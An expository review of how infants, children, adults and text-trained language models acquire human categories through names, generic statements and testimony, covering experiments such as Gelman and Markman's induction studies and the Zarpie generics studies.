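# Language and testimony as a source of human categories for learners trained on text

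## What it means to get a category from language

People sort the world into categories such as birds, debts and diseases. They learn many of these from other people, through names, general statements such as "birds lay eggs", and claims they cannot check. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from written examples of this language. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far a model acquires human categories when it learns the words, partly because they disagree about what it means to acquire a category.

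A small child who sees a whale in a picture book may well call it a fish. That is a sensible guess from what she can see, since the animal has fins, lives in the sea and looks a good deal like a tuna. When an adult tells her that whales are mammals, not fish, she accepts this, although she has never seen a whale give birth or feed its calf. A language model has never seen a whale, or water, and has only read about them in field guides, novels and campaign leaflets. Both the child and the model will answer no if asked whether a whale is a fish.

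Adults reliably have to teach children that whales are not fish, as the philosopher Dupré notes in *Are Whales Fish?*, and he doubts that children could learn this by looking more closely at whales. English speakers once counted the whale and the sturgeon as the "royal fish". Biology gives good grounds for grouping whales with other mammals, but "fish" is a looser, everyday word. It covers sharks and salmon, which are barely more closely related to each other than either is to lampreys. On Dupré's account, teachers could have told children that whales are mammalian fish without contradicting any fact of zoology. Even readers who don't fully accept his view can see that the answer depends on convention as well as discovery. In *Pragmatic and prescriptive aspects of children's categorization*, Kalish (2007) asks whether a child who calls a whale a fish is making an error or just describing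 an interesting similarity. She may be doing both, because she is right about the whale's shape but wrong about the convention, which she can learn only from other people.

### The basic terms

A *category* is a set of things that people treat as alike for some purpose. A *concept* is the internal representation a learner uses to sort things into a category and reason about it. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho make the same distinction in *Categorization and Concepts*, where the category of dogs consists of the dogs in the world and the concept is whatever psychological state stands for thoughts of dogs. A *label* is a word that speakers apply to the members of a category. The three can change separately. When the child accepts the correction, her label for the animal stays "whale", her category of fish loses some members, and her concept of a whale gains expectations about milk and lungs.

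The adult's correction, "whales are mammals", is a *generic statement*, a sentence about a kind as a whole that can be true despite exceptions. "Whales bear live young" is also true, although no male or immature whale does so. It is hard to say how many exceptions a generic allows. Leslie observes in *Generics* that people accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", though only female ducks lay eggs. They also accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which is true of less than 1% of mosquitoes, but reject "books are paperbacks", which is true of more than 80% of books. A listener therefore learns something about the kind from a generic, but not how many of its members have the property.

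Gelman (2017) treats labels and generics as the two universal devices by which language transmits categories, and proposes that both carry two assumptions. The first is that there is a correct way to apply the word, which helps the category pass between speakers with little change. The second is *essentialism*, the belief that members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. A child who hears that a whale is a mammal can assume that something makes it one, and learn later what that is.

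*Testimony* is whatever a learner accepts, without checking, because someone said or wrote it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, the term applies whenever one person tells another something, not just in court. Much ordinary knowledge has no other source. *Storybooks aren't just for fun*, a study of how mothers and toddlers share picture books, gives the examples of the ice age, the planet Jupiter and atoms, which most people know a little about but hardly anyone has observed.

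A *text-trained model* is a neural network, a large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, whose main training is predicting the next piece of human-written text. A training program takes a passage from a large collection, hides what follows, and has the network give a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every "token", which is a word or a fragment of one). Suppose the passage is "The whale came up to" and the hidden word is "breathe". The program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that word. The penalty is about 0.7 if the probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of words. The program never supplies a definition of a whale, but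 the network's predictions improve as its numbers come to reflect that whales surface, breathe air and have calves. Developers usually follow this with *post-training*, which uses examples, human ratings or automatically scored tasks, and many current models also take in images. The model in the whale example is trained only to predict text.

*Distributional learning* is learning about words from the other words that appear near them in text. "Whale" appears near "pod", "blubber" and "harpoon", and "dolphin" appears near "pod" and "fin", but neither often appears near "invoice". A model records these patterns in an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a word or passage. The numbers work like coordinates, so a researcher can measure the distance between two items and check whether "whale" is closer to "dog" or to "tuna". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on concepts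 acknowledges that such a space may in places reflect the structure of the world, such as the visual relations between colours, as well as the structure of language.

*Grounding* is a connection between a word and perception, action or the thing it stands for, beyond the word's links to other words. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) distinguishes direct grounding, which comes through the senses and through handling things, from indirect grounding, which comes through verbal description. A child who has never seen a whale can ground the word indirectly, through a description that mentions fish, milk and great size, because she has met those directly. Harnad holds that indirect grounding depends on direct grounding, and since a model such as ChatGPT has no direct grounding, he denies that it understands what it writes. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) instead divides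 grounding into perceptual grounding, grounding through reliable channels of information from the world, and grounding through taking part in a community that gives and asks for reasons. It concludes that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. The division is useful even to a reader who doubts that conclusion, since a model that has never perceived a whale may still receive information about whales through a long chain that starts with whalers and biologists who have.

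### Two routes to a category

A learner can form a category from its own observations. Babies do this in the first months of life, long before they speak. According to *The experiential basis of concepts*, how they divide their attention shows that they can tell animals from humans and dogs from cats. Words then name the groups a child has already formed and split them further, for example by dividing dogs into terriers and sheepdogs.

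A learner can also take a category from people who already have it. A child who thinks "dog" means any four-legged mammal will soon find that nobody understands her when she calls a sheep a dog, and she will adjust. *Avoiding Conflict* discusses this as the socialization hypothesis, on which children learn from the people around them which concepts go with which words. The corresponding claim for a text-trained model is the *inheritance of categories*, on which the model got its human categories from its training language rather than finding them independently.

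Most real learning mixes finding categories with inheriting them. A child might group streamlined swimmers together by herself but learn the category of mammals from adults. The distinction takes more care with a language model, because it can observe only text. Suppose no one ever told the model explicitly that whales belong with bats and dogs, and it inferred the grouping from many scattered remarks about milk and calves. It did some of the finding itself, but the category still counts as inherited, because the people who wrote those remarks already had it and chose their words accordingly.

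A match between a learner's categories and people's does not show how the learner acquired them, because it has two possible explanations. The learner may have copied the categories from people, or the world may be so clearly divided that any observer would draw the same boundaries. The general claim that the world's structure leads very different learners to similar categories is called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. The second explanation is a serious possibility for animals. *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla* reviews evidence that infants, who cannot yet have biological concepts, sort animals in ways that correspond to adult biology, and that folk and scientific categories converge to a great extent across cultures. Culture appears to matter more for artifacts and more abstract groupings.

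A learner can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. In *Preschool children's taxonomic knowledge of animal species*, Allen (2015) had 75 English children aged three to five sort plastic models into fish and non-fish. The three-year-olds were better than the five-year-olds at excluding animals such as the dolphin and the octopus. They seem to have accepted only what looked like a typical fish, whereas the older children had noticed that fish move through water and included other animals that do the same. Someone who saw only where the children put the dolphin would have wrongly concluded that the younger ones knew more zoology.

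Arbitrary boundaries are stronger evidence that a learner got a category from language, because the learner is less likely to arrive at them independently. English speakers generally don't count dolphins as whales, even though dolphins are more closely related to toothed whales than toothed whales are to baleen whales. The boundary follows size and usage rather than descent. A learner that draws it in the same place has probably followed the word, although one that sorted sea mammals by size alone might do the same. Better evidence comes from changing what learners hear while keeping what they see the same. *Mind Melds* did this by giving some people, but not others, nonsense names for two families of shapes.

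### Five questions of increasing depth

A learner that shares a category with people may share only its outermost layer or much more. The five questions that follow test progressively deeper layers. Their order is rough, since a learner can get a deeper layer right and a shallower one wrong. For example, a child may know that a whale has to come up for air but still call it a fish.

One way to test whether a learner shares a category with other speakers is to check whether they agree on which things the word covers. A tester could list sperm whale, dolphin, tuna and whale shark, and ask which are fish. A modern schoolchild and an English speaker from the time when whales were called "royal fish" would disagree about the sperm whale. A model that has read widely should do well on this test because many authors have written the answers down, but a good score means little for the same reason,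 since a learner could memorise the list without understanding the category.

Two learners that agree on which items belong to a category may still organise those items differently. The best-studied part of this internal structure is *typicality*, how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. A dog is a more typical mammal than a whale, and people are slower and less accurate when they sort atypical members. An item can also resemble members of a category it doesn't belong to. Goldstone and colleagues cite research in which people credited whales and dolphins with many of the features characteristic of fish but still classified them as mammals. A learner with the human structure would do the same. If it rated the whale as good a mammal as the dog, its concept of a mammal would differ from the human one, even if it classified every animal correctly.

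People use categories largely to guess at what they have not observed, so one question is whether the learner draws the same inferences. Psychologists call the central case *property induction*, which means inferring that a feature of some members of a category belongs to others. In *Categories and induction in young children* (Gelman and Markman, 1986), four-year-olds heard that a tropical fish, labelled "fish", breathes underwater and that a dolphin pops above the water to breathe. They then saw a shark that looked like the dolphin but was labelled "fish", and had to say how it breathes. Across twenty such sets of pictures, the children followed the label 68% of the time, against 53% correct when they had no facts to go on. For properties such as weight, where the label is a poor guide, they followed it only 49% of the time, no more than chance.

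Researchers disagree about how the children used the label. *Inductive generalization with familiar categories* presents a rival account, in which hearing the same word for two animals merely makes them seem more alike. The Association for Psychological Science's *To children (but not adults) a rose by any other name* describes an experiment with invented creatures. When a creature's name conflicted with its conspicuous moving head, most adults relied on the name, while young children tended to rely on the head. For the whale, the adult pattern is to infer warm blood and milk from the word "mammal", but not fur or legs.

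A learner with enough stored facts could do all of this without any general grasp of the category, so it matters whether it extends the category to new cases as people do. These must be cases that nobody has settled in print. One example is an animal that was born to whales but surgically altered to look and swim exactly like a shark. People who hear a similar story about a creature that looks like a raccoon but has a skunk's organs, parents and offspring often call it a skunk. Dupré offers a puzzle about an animal that is already a fish. The lungfish *Protopterus* gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills, and he doubts that it would stop being a fish if evolution removed them altogether. The question is whether the learner judges such cases as people do and hesitates over the same ones.

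A learner might pass all of these tests by knowing how people use a category, without using the category in its own decisions. People act on the difference between whales and fish. Dupré remarks that many people who would eat a tuna sandwich feel some outrage when offered a whale steak, and a long legal battle in nineteenth-century New York was about whether a tax on fish oil applied to whale oil. A visiting merchant could have used the court's category to predict the tax bill without adopting the category himself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws a related distinction within a single mind, between a concept that gives a thinker access to a piece of information and one that disposes her to go straight from "whale" to "mammal" whenever she thinks of a whale.

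The gap between what a model says about a category and how it uses the category could be wide, because the model has read whalers, tax lawyers and marine biologists and can write like any of them. Suppose somebody asks it to design a holding tank for a stranded whale calf, without mentioning mammals or breathing. If the plan gives the calf an open surface and room to reach it, then at least the part of the category "mammal" that concerns lungs has influenced the model's decision. If the plan has a sealed lid and the model still answers that whales are mammals, then it has learned what people say about whales but doesn't use it.

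## Experiments on naming: how labels change the categories people form

Psychologists test how a name affects a category by showing several groups of people the same objects and changing only what each group hears. If one group then sorts the objects differently, or draws different conclusions about them, the words are the likely cause. Researchers have done this with people of almost every age from three months to seventy years.

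### What infants group by eye, and what names add

Babies can tell dogs from cats long before they speak. *Infants' rapid learning about self-propelled objects* (2017) reviews research in which infants of three and four months also formed broader groups, such as animals or furniture, from photographs alone. An experiment on naming therefore has to show that a name changes the groups infants might have formed without it.

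Babies can't say which pictures belong together, so most of these experiments rely on babies losing interest in things that seem alike. An experimenter shows a baby several members of one category, then a new member next to something from outside the category. The baby has seen neither before, but if she has formed the category, the new member should seem more familiar and she should look longer at the other item.

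Names affect babies' performance on categorization tests as early as three months. *The nature of label-induced categories* (Pomiechowska, Takács and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which babies of three and four months saw eight dinosaurs, each with a phrase such as "Look at the toma!". Afterwards they looked longer at a fish than at a new dinosaur. The calls of other primates also help babies form categories at that age. Beeps ordinarily don't, but they can help six-month-olds who have watched one adult answer another in beeps. At first, a sound may help because it seems to be part of a conversation, rather than because it is a word.

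By seven months, whether objects share a name affects what infants remember about them. In *A principled link between object naming and representation is available to infants*, LaTourrette, Chan and Waxman (2023) showed the same objects to 96 seven-month-olds and 55 twelve-month-olds, then tested which ones they recognised. Infants who heard one name for all the objects tended to remember what the objects had in common, while those who heard a separate name for each tended to remember what made each one different.

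Names can also affect how many categories an infant forms. *Sculpting infants' early language* (Northwestern University, 2016) describes an experiment by Havy and Waxman in which nine-month-olds watched cartoon creatures that varied gradually between two extremes. Creatures from one end always moved left, and those from the other end always moved right. Some infants heard the same new word for every creature, while others heard a different word for each end. When new creatures appeared in the middle of the screen, the infants who had heard two words looked ahead to the correct side. Those who had heard one word searched on both sides, although they had watched the same movements.

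Comparing one word with two doesn't show which condition changed how infants grouped the creatures. Two words may have split a range that infants would otherwise have treated as a single group, or one word may have led them to group creatures that they would otherwise have separated. Pomiechowska and colleagues cite Althaus and Westermann (2016), which tested 80 ten-month-olds on a similar range of blended pictures, as evidence that names help infants divide a continuum. They also cite experiments by Plunkett, Hu and Cohen (2008) in which names led infants to replace the categories they had formed by eye with ones that had different boundaries.

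In all these experiments, the objects that shared a name also looked somewhat alike. The infants may have stored only these common features, and the name may have drawn their attention to them, as the title of *Labels Direct Infants' Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning* suggests. Pomiechowska and colleagues removed the common features. An experimenter showed nine-month-olds six unfamiliar objects for a minute each, calling three of them "tacok" and three "bitye", invented words that sound Hungarian. The researchers assigned the words to the objects at random, in different combinations for different infants, so nothing visible united either group.

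The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp while the infants saw photographs of, for example, three tacoks and one bitye. They could not use a looking test because nobody can tell by looking whether a new object is a tacok. Each object appeared equally often, but tacoks made up 75% of the pictures and the bitye 25%. A brain rhythm in the alpha band typically weakens more when something rare appears, and in these infants it weakened more for the object with the rarer name. The effect appeared over the left side of the head. It was borderline in the first sample, where 12 of 14 infants showed it, but clear in a replication, where 18 of 20 did.

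The researchers conclude that the infants had stored some marker for each category, in addition to the features of the individual objects. They leave open whether the marker was the word or a mental symbol with no word attached. However, the infants could have grouped the objects by when they saw them rather than by name, because the experimenter presented all three objects with one name before any with the other. No infants saw the objects in that order without names, so the experiment doesn't rule this out. In adults, the same researchers found a weaker version of the effect when they grouped objects by location and gave them no names.

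In the best-known infant experiment, Waxman and Markow (1995) tested 12- and 13-month-olds with toys. *Consistent (but not variable) names as invitations to form object categories* (Waxman and Braun, 2005) describes the procedure. An experimenter handed each infant four toys from one category, such as animals, one at a time. With some infants she used an invented word, as in "See the blicket?", and with others she said only "See here?". She then offered each infant another animal and a piece of fruit, using the same neutral phrase for all of them. The infants who had heard the invented word reliably preferred the fruit, while the others showed no reliable preference. At this age an invented adjective ("the blick-ish one") worked as well as a noun.

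Any new word might have made the infants pay more attention, whether or not the toys shared it. Waxman and Braun tested this with 54 infants in three groups. One group heard the same noun for three of the four toys, one heard a different noun for each of those three, and one heard no noun. The infants who heard a single noun gave 64% of their attention to the outsider, reliably more than half. The other groups gave it 56% and 57%, neither reliably above chance. These gaps are modest, but 16 of the 18 infants who heard one noun favoured the outsider, compared with 12 and 10 of the 18 in the other groups. *The precision of 12-month-old infants' link between language and categorization* reports that another 24 infants, who heard a different name for each object, also stayed at chance, with 52%.

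These results concern broad categories such as animals and tools. With narrow categories such as horses, Waxman and Markow's infants did so well without a new word that hearing one could hardly improve their performance. This fits the work on younger babies and suggests that names matter most when the members of a category don't look much alike.

Showing that words help infants form categories is harder than showing that words and other sounds have different effects. As *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* notes, infants in other studies formed categories while looking at pictures in silence, so it is unclear what the labels added. Comparing words with tones can't settle this, because an odd tone might distract infants even if a word gave them no help. Waxman and Markow's comparison is better, since both groups heard speech. Words may also have less of an advantage over other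 signals than the early studies suggested. In *Words and arbitrary actions in early object categorization*, Bothe, Trouillet and colleagues (2024) showed 90 infants videos of objects from one category, accompanied by a word, an arbitrary action or both. Infants given only the word and those given only the action both looked less as the videos went on, a sign that they had grown used to the category. The researchers found only weak evidence that words worked better.

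Outside the laboratory, children hear names for only a small part of what they see. *Sparse labels, no problems* tested two-year-olds on creatures from Havy and Waxman's collection, mixed with unrelated distractors. The experimenters named only the first two objects, and the children still learned the category. A few names may therefore be enough for a child to start forming a category, then develop it by looking at unnamed examples.

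### From a shared name to a shared hidden property

A name can also change what children expect of things they haven't yet tried. In *Distinct Labels Attenuate 15-Month-Olds' Attention to Shape in an Inductive Inference Task*, Graham and colleagues (2013) had an experimenter show infants an object that made a sound when she shook it. She then gave them a second object, which she had disabled so that it made no sound. Infants who had heard the same name for both objects shook the silent one more than infants who had heard two different names, which suggests the shared name led them to expect the sound.

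Gelman and Markman tested names against appearance more directly, in the experiment with the tropical fish, the dolphin and the shark. Another of their twenty picture sets began with a gray squirrel that "eats bugs" and a brown rabbit that "eats grass". The third picture showed a kaibab squirrel, which looks more like the rabbit. The experimenter called it a squirrel and asked whether it eats bugs or grass. To check that the pictures were misleading, Gelman and Markman had adults rate how alike they looked on a scale from 1 to 7. The pairs chosen to look alike averaged about 5.5, and the pairs with the same name averaged about 2.5.

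Four-year-olds gave the expected answer 68% of the time when name and looks conflicted, and 88% of the time when the experimenter changed the names so that the two agreed, so misleading looks did affect their answers. But 37% of the children who faced the conflict followed the name consistently, and none consistently followed looks. The experimenter told a second group that both answers were good and that they should pick the best one. These children followed the name 73% of the time, and half of them did so consistently. College students who answered harder questions about the same sets followed the name 86% of the time.

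For older children, the form of the word matters as well. *Constraints on Social Categorization* (2016) reviews studies by Gelman and Heyman in which a noun for a type of person led children to stronger inferences than an adjective or a description. Children infer more about a girl when told she is a "carrot-eater" than when told she eats carrots whenever she can. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but the noun suggests that it belongs to a type of person.

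### Is a name a sign of a kind or one more feature?

Researchers disagree about why children follow names. Gelman and Markman propose that children take a shared noun as a sign that two things belong to the same kind, and expect members of a kind to share hidden properties. In the psychologists Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher's account, called SINC (for similarity, induction, naming and categorization), a young child compares everything she perceives about two objects, including the word she hears with each, and extends the property to whichever object is more similar overall. This account doesn't require children to think about kinds.

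A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose similarity starts at 1, and every visible difference between two animals multiplies it by 0.7. If the kaibab squirrel differs from the gray squirrel in three visible ways, their similarity is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. If the kaibab squirrel differs from the rabbit in only one way, their similarity is 0.7. A child who chooses in proportion to similarity will pick the gray squirrel about a third of the time. Now suppose a difference in name multiplies similarity by 0.2. The similarity between the two squirrels stays at 0.34 because they share a name, but the kaibab squirrel's similarity to the rabbit drops to 0.14. The child now picks the gray squirrel 71% of the time, close to what four-year-olds did, using only the animals' looks and names.

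Sloutsky and Fisher's mathematical model reproduced the pattern in Gelman and Markman's data, so researchers can't use the percentages from that experiment to choose between the two accounts. They have to look for cases in which the accounts make different predictions.

If a shared label makes two animals seem more alike only because it sounds the same, the effect should disappear when the experimenter calls one a "rabbit" and the other a "bunny". Gelman and Markman tried this with 16 children, who still chose by category 63% of the time, reliably above chance. That favours the idea that children reason about kinds, though only one of the 16 chose by category consistently.

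Gelman and Markman also gave children a task in which the kind was irrelevant. The experimenter put coloured dots on the first two pictures, and the children chose a dot for the third. If a shared name simply made two pictures seem more alike, children might be expected to give those pictures matching dots too. They chose by name only 57% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. However, 57% is close to the 63% for synonyms, and Gelman and Markman allow that children may have a slight bias towards the category even in this task.

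Stronger evidence against the feature account comes from infants. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment by Keates and Graham in which 16-month-olds used a new word to guide their inferences only when a live speaker said it as a noun in a phrase that named the object. When the word was recorded, spoken alone, or used as an adjective, the infants relied on appearance instead. They could hear the word in every version, so a theory that treats a word as a perceived feature must also explain why most versions had no effect.

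If children follow names because they understand what a speaker is doing, children who find communication difficult might follow them less. Parrillas-Manchón, Castroviejo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Labeling Effect in Autistic Children*, repeated the experiment with the silent object on 30 autistic children, two of whom they had to exclude. Children who heard the same name for both objects did not try significantly harder to get a sound from the silent one than children who heard different names. This result only hints that autistic children follow names less, because the groups had just 13 and 15 children and the researchers compared them with published results for infants instead of testing other children for comparison.

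The feature account better fits the results for words that describe an object without saying what kind of thing it is. In *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, Godwin and Fisher told 160 children that, for example, a spotted dog "has zerb cells inside", and asked whether a brown dog or a spotted cow has them too. One group heard the names "dog" and "cow", another heard "the spotted one" and "the brown one", and a third heard only "this one". The table gives the approximate percentage of choices that went to the object of the same kind, here the brown dog.

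| Age | No names | Category names | Descriptive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 59 | 60 | 37 |
| 4 years | 55 | 80 | 32 |
| 5 years | 66 | 79 | 38 |

"Spotted" isn't the name of a kind, but it drew children of all three ages towards the cow, as the feature account predicts. A defender of the other account could reply that the word may have worked as a hint, not as an added feature, because an adult who asks about "the spotted one" implies that the spots matter. The result for three-year-olds who heard category names doesn't fit either account well, since both predict that the names would help. The feature account also predicts that young children who hear no names will favour the lookalike, but when Godwin and Fisher tested 57 other children on the same pictures without names, the three-year-olds chose at chance.

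Pomiechowska's experiment with unrelated objects doesn't settle the matter, because the word "tacok" could have been either a sign that three objects were of one kind or the only feature they shared. The evidence as a whole suggests that by 16 months children treat a name as more than a sound that happens to accompany an object. It does not show that four-year-olds think about hidden kinds whenever they hear a name, and the earlier experiment in which young children relied on a creature's moving head rather than its name suggests that they often don't.

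### Names in adult categories

Adults know that nouns name kinds. A harder test is whether a name affects learning when they already have all the information they need to learn the category. Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) asked adults to learn which of two types of alien to approach and which to escape from. Some also learned a nonsense name for each type. The names were redundant, because everyone knew there were two types and the names didn't indicate which one was safe. *Mind Melds* reports that people who had the names were still better at learning which aliens belonged to which type.

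Lupyan explains this with his label-feedback hypothesis. A name applies to every member of a category, while an individual quirk appears in only a few, so as a learner meets more members, the name becomes most strongly linked to the features that distinguish the category. Later, when she sees another member, the name comes to mind and makes those features more prominent, so the item seems more typical than it otherwise would. On this view, a name changes how much weight the other features carry, rather than just being one more feature.

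If names help in this way, it should matter which features a language makes easy to name. Lupyan and Zettersten, in *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, call this ease *nameability*. They argue against the view that people first have concepts and then attach words to them. The US National Park Service separates trees from shrubs with a rule of thumb about height and trunk thickness, so even "tree" may not be a category that anyone would find in nature. English speakers also use "on" for a plate on a table, a painting on a wall and a handle on a door. Learning English requires people to notice what these have in common, though other people could notice it too. Lupyan and Zettersten accept that people must be able to perceive some difference before a name can sharpen it.

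*Finding categories through words* (Zettersten and Lupyan, 2020) reports experiments in which people learned categories more easily when the features that distinguished them were easy to name. Comparisons between languages provide further evidence. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has a single word, "nol", for the colours that English divides into blue and green, and according to Waxman its speakers are less likely to remember differences between such shades. But speakers of different languages also differ in many other ways, and a feature that is easy to name may also be more familiar.

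Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan avoided these problems in *Mind Melds* by inventing both the shapes and the names. They drew two irregular outlines that were easy to tell apart but hard to describe, and distorted each one to make a family of shapes. They then randomly assigned 129 students to three groups. The first group did a matching task, in which a shape appeared and vanished, and the student then picked it out from a pair. Each time, a voice said "a talp" or "a gek", depending on the family. The second group did the same task but heard white noise instead of the names, and the third, the baseline, skipped it. All the students then dragged twenty shapes around a screen so that similar ones lay close together.

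The researchers tested whether names had made people's judgments of similarity agree more. For each student, they measured the distance between every pair of shapes and checked how closely the ranking of those distances matched the rankings of others in the same group. The score is essentially a correlation, so zero means no agreement. It averaged 0.20 for students who had heard names, 0.12 for those who had heard noise and 0.11 for the baseline group. Practice with the shapes made almost no difference to agreement without the names.

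The agreement between students was explained by how far apart each student placed the two families compared with the spread inside each one. When the researchers adjusted for this, the advantage of the group with names disappeared. The label-feedback hypothesis predicts this result, since people who see each shape as more typical of its family will also see the shapes more as other people do. Students may also have taken the names as a cue to make two piles, since 53% of those who heard them made exactly two clusters, against 33% with noise and 20% in the baseline group, but the number of clusters did not explain the agreement.

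The students who heard names had been slower on the matching task, so they might have studied the shapes for longer. Suffill and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 122 people online, and this time the two groups took equally long. The shapes were distorted circles and squares, which everybody already had words for. Agreement was higher than in the first experiment in all three groups, at 0.35 with names, 0.27 with noise and 0.21 in the baseline group. The nonsense names still helped, although in this experiment the clearer separation of the two families accounted for only part of their advantage over noise.

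Even with names, people's arrangements differed a great deal, with a correlation of only 0.35. The experiments also can't show that only words have this effect, because the researchers compared spoken names with noise and did not test other markers, such as a symbol or a coloured border.

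## Experiments on generic statements, in children and in models

A child who hears the same name for several animals can tell that they belong together. If she also hears a generic statement about them, such as "bears sleep through the winter", she learns something they have in common, even if she has never seen a bear. Psychologists have tested what children and adults conclude from such statements, and researchers have recently given one of those tests to models.

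### Why generics are odd

No known language has a word or ending that always marks a sentence as generic. In English, "birds lay eggs" is about birds as a kind, while "birds are singing outside my window" is about a few particular birds, although both begin with the same plural noun. Generics can also begin with "a" or "the", as in "the lion is a noble beast". According to *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025), listeners have to use clues such as tense, context and intonation to tell whether a sentence is generic, and children do this by preschool age.

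Leslie's examples of ducks and paperbacks showed that a generic can be true when only a minority of the group fits it, and false when a majority does. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, add the example "Canadians are right-handed", which is false although most Canadians are right-handed. One reason may be that right-handedness doesn't distinguish Canadians from other people. People who know that 25% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans support a policy will accept "Democrats support the policy", though they reject "most Democrats support the policy".

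People accept a generic on little evidence but draw strong conclusions from it. In experiments with invented animals, adults judged "lorches have purple feathers" to be true even when only 10% or 30% of lorches had them. When given only the sentence, they assumed that nearly all lorches had purple feathers. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) give the example of "parrots carry psittacosis". Somebody who knew nothing else about the disease could reasonably conclude that most or all parrots have it.

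This mismatch matters when people pass categories on. A traveller who sees three purple lorches in a flock of ten can sincerely say that lorches have purple feathers, and a friend at home will picture the whole species as purple. Both are using English correctly, but the friend now thinks lorches are more alike than they are.

Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie cite studies in English, Mandarin and Quechua in which children understood generics at a younger age than words for quantities, such as "all", "most" and "many". Children who hear a sentence with one of these words often later remember it as a generic. Adults make the same mistake less often, and they don't make it with "some".

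### What children do with a generic

Gelman, Star and Flukes (2002) tested whether people take a generic to be about all members of a category, some of them, or something in between. After checking that participants recognised the animals and understood "all" and "some", they told four-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar fact about "all bears", "bears" or "some bears", then asked whether a particular bear in a picture had the property too. According to *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026), both children and adults extended the property most after "all bears", less after "bears" and least after "some bears".

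Logic explains only part of this ordering. If all bears have a property, then a particular bear must have it, and if some bears do, then it may or may not. Logic doesn't determine how confident a listener should be after hearing "bears", because the sentence allows an unspecified number of exceptions. By the age of four, children, like adults, are more confident after hearing "bears" than "some bears", and less confident than after hearing "all bears".

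A generic can also help a child form a category. Rhodes, Leslie and colleagues tested this at a children's museum in Manhattan, in *The role of generic language in the early development of social categorization*. They showed two-year-olds pictures of six people, one at a time, all wearing the same colour. Some children heard, "Look, this is a Zarpie! Zarpies whisper when they talk." Others heard the same name with a description of only the person in the picture ("This Zarpie whispers"), and a third group heard no name. The children then saw pairs of new people, one in red and one in blue, and had to point to another Zarpie, or to "another one" if they hadn't heard the name.

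The researchers tested two more groups of toddlers to work out which feature of the generic mattered. One group heard the name without any description, and the other heard plural sentences about particular people. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the person in the right colour.

| What the toddlers heard | Right colour |
|---|---|
| "Zarpies whisper when they talk" | 74% |
| "These Zarpies whisper when they talk" | 56% |
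| "This is a Zarpie", with no description | 55% |
| "This Zarpie whispers when she talks" | 50% |
| "This one whispers when she talks" | 41% |

Only the children who heard generics chose the right colour reliably more than half the time. The groups that heard "these Zarpies" or the name alone had just 15 and 17 children, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. In the experiments on naming, by contrast, a single noun was enough for one-year-olds to group toy animals. Animals have a lot in common besides their name, whereas the Zarpies shared only the colour of their clothes, which a toddler has little reason to think important. The generic may have given the children a reason. Sentences about "this Zarpie" worked better as children approached three, so generics may help most when children are just starting to learn which differences between people are important.

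### From generics to hidden natures

The toddlers had learned who counts as a Zarpie. Older children might also become essentialists about the group, believing that a shared hidden nature makes someone a Zarpie. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012), in *Cultural transmission of social essentialism*, tested this with an invented group whose members differed in race, ethnicity, age and sex, so that the group didn't match any familiar way of dividing people. Hearing generics about the group led both four-year-olds and adults to form essentialist beliefs about it.

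Later versions of the experiment use a 16-page picture book with a different Zarpie on each page. Some children hear "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", and others hear "this Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". The experimenter then asks whether Zarpies are born with the fear and so would have it wherever they grew up, whether most Zarpies share it, and whether a Zarpie could be different. In the 2012 study, children also predicted whether a baby would grow up to have the group's traits or American ones. Across these experiments, adults and children aged four to nine gave more essentialist answers after generics than after sentences about individuals, and the difference lasted for at least several days.

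In their third study, Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek tested the reverse effect, of belief on speech. They led some parents to hold essentialist beliefs about an invented group, the Zarpies, and those parents then used more generics when they discussed the group with their children. Essentialism could therefore pass from parent to child without anyone stating it. A parent who thinks Zarpies share a hidden nature tends to say "Zarpies do this", and the child infers the hidden nature from the form of the sentence.

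A group's members may also share a trait because they all grew up in the same culture. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, argue that generics lead children to expect a stable pattern, but not necessarily an inborn one. They used 16 generics to tell 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented group, the Vawnsies. Half heard about biological traits, such as feeling sick after drinking milk, and half about cultural ones, such as believing that fish talk to God.

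Noyes and Keil separated two measures earlier studies had combined into one score. The first was whether children thought a trait belonged to Vawnsies as a kind. The experimenter pointed out that a Vawnsie had, for example, freckles on his feet, and asked whether that was because he was a Vawnsie. Children agreed 87% of the time, and every age group agreed more often than for a trait the experimenter had mentioned only for one individual.

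The second measure was whether children thought the traits were inborn. The experimenter described a baby whose mother was a Vawnsie but who grew up with an American woman, and asked whether the child would have the Vawnsies' traits. Six- and seven-year-olds said yes 69% of the time for biological traits, but only 23% for cultural ones. Eight- and nine-year-olds and adults answered similarly. Four- and five-year-olds didn't distinguish between the two kinds of trait, and said yes 38% of the time overall, reliably less than half. They seem to have assumed that Vawnsies pick up their traits from the people around them.

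This is good evidence that children can think of a group as a real kind without thinking that its traits are inborn. It is weaker evidence about the effect of generics, because every child in the experiment heard generics about Vawnsies. The four- and five-year-olds might have said yes even less often if they had heard only about individuals, and the Zarpie experiments rely on that comparison.

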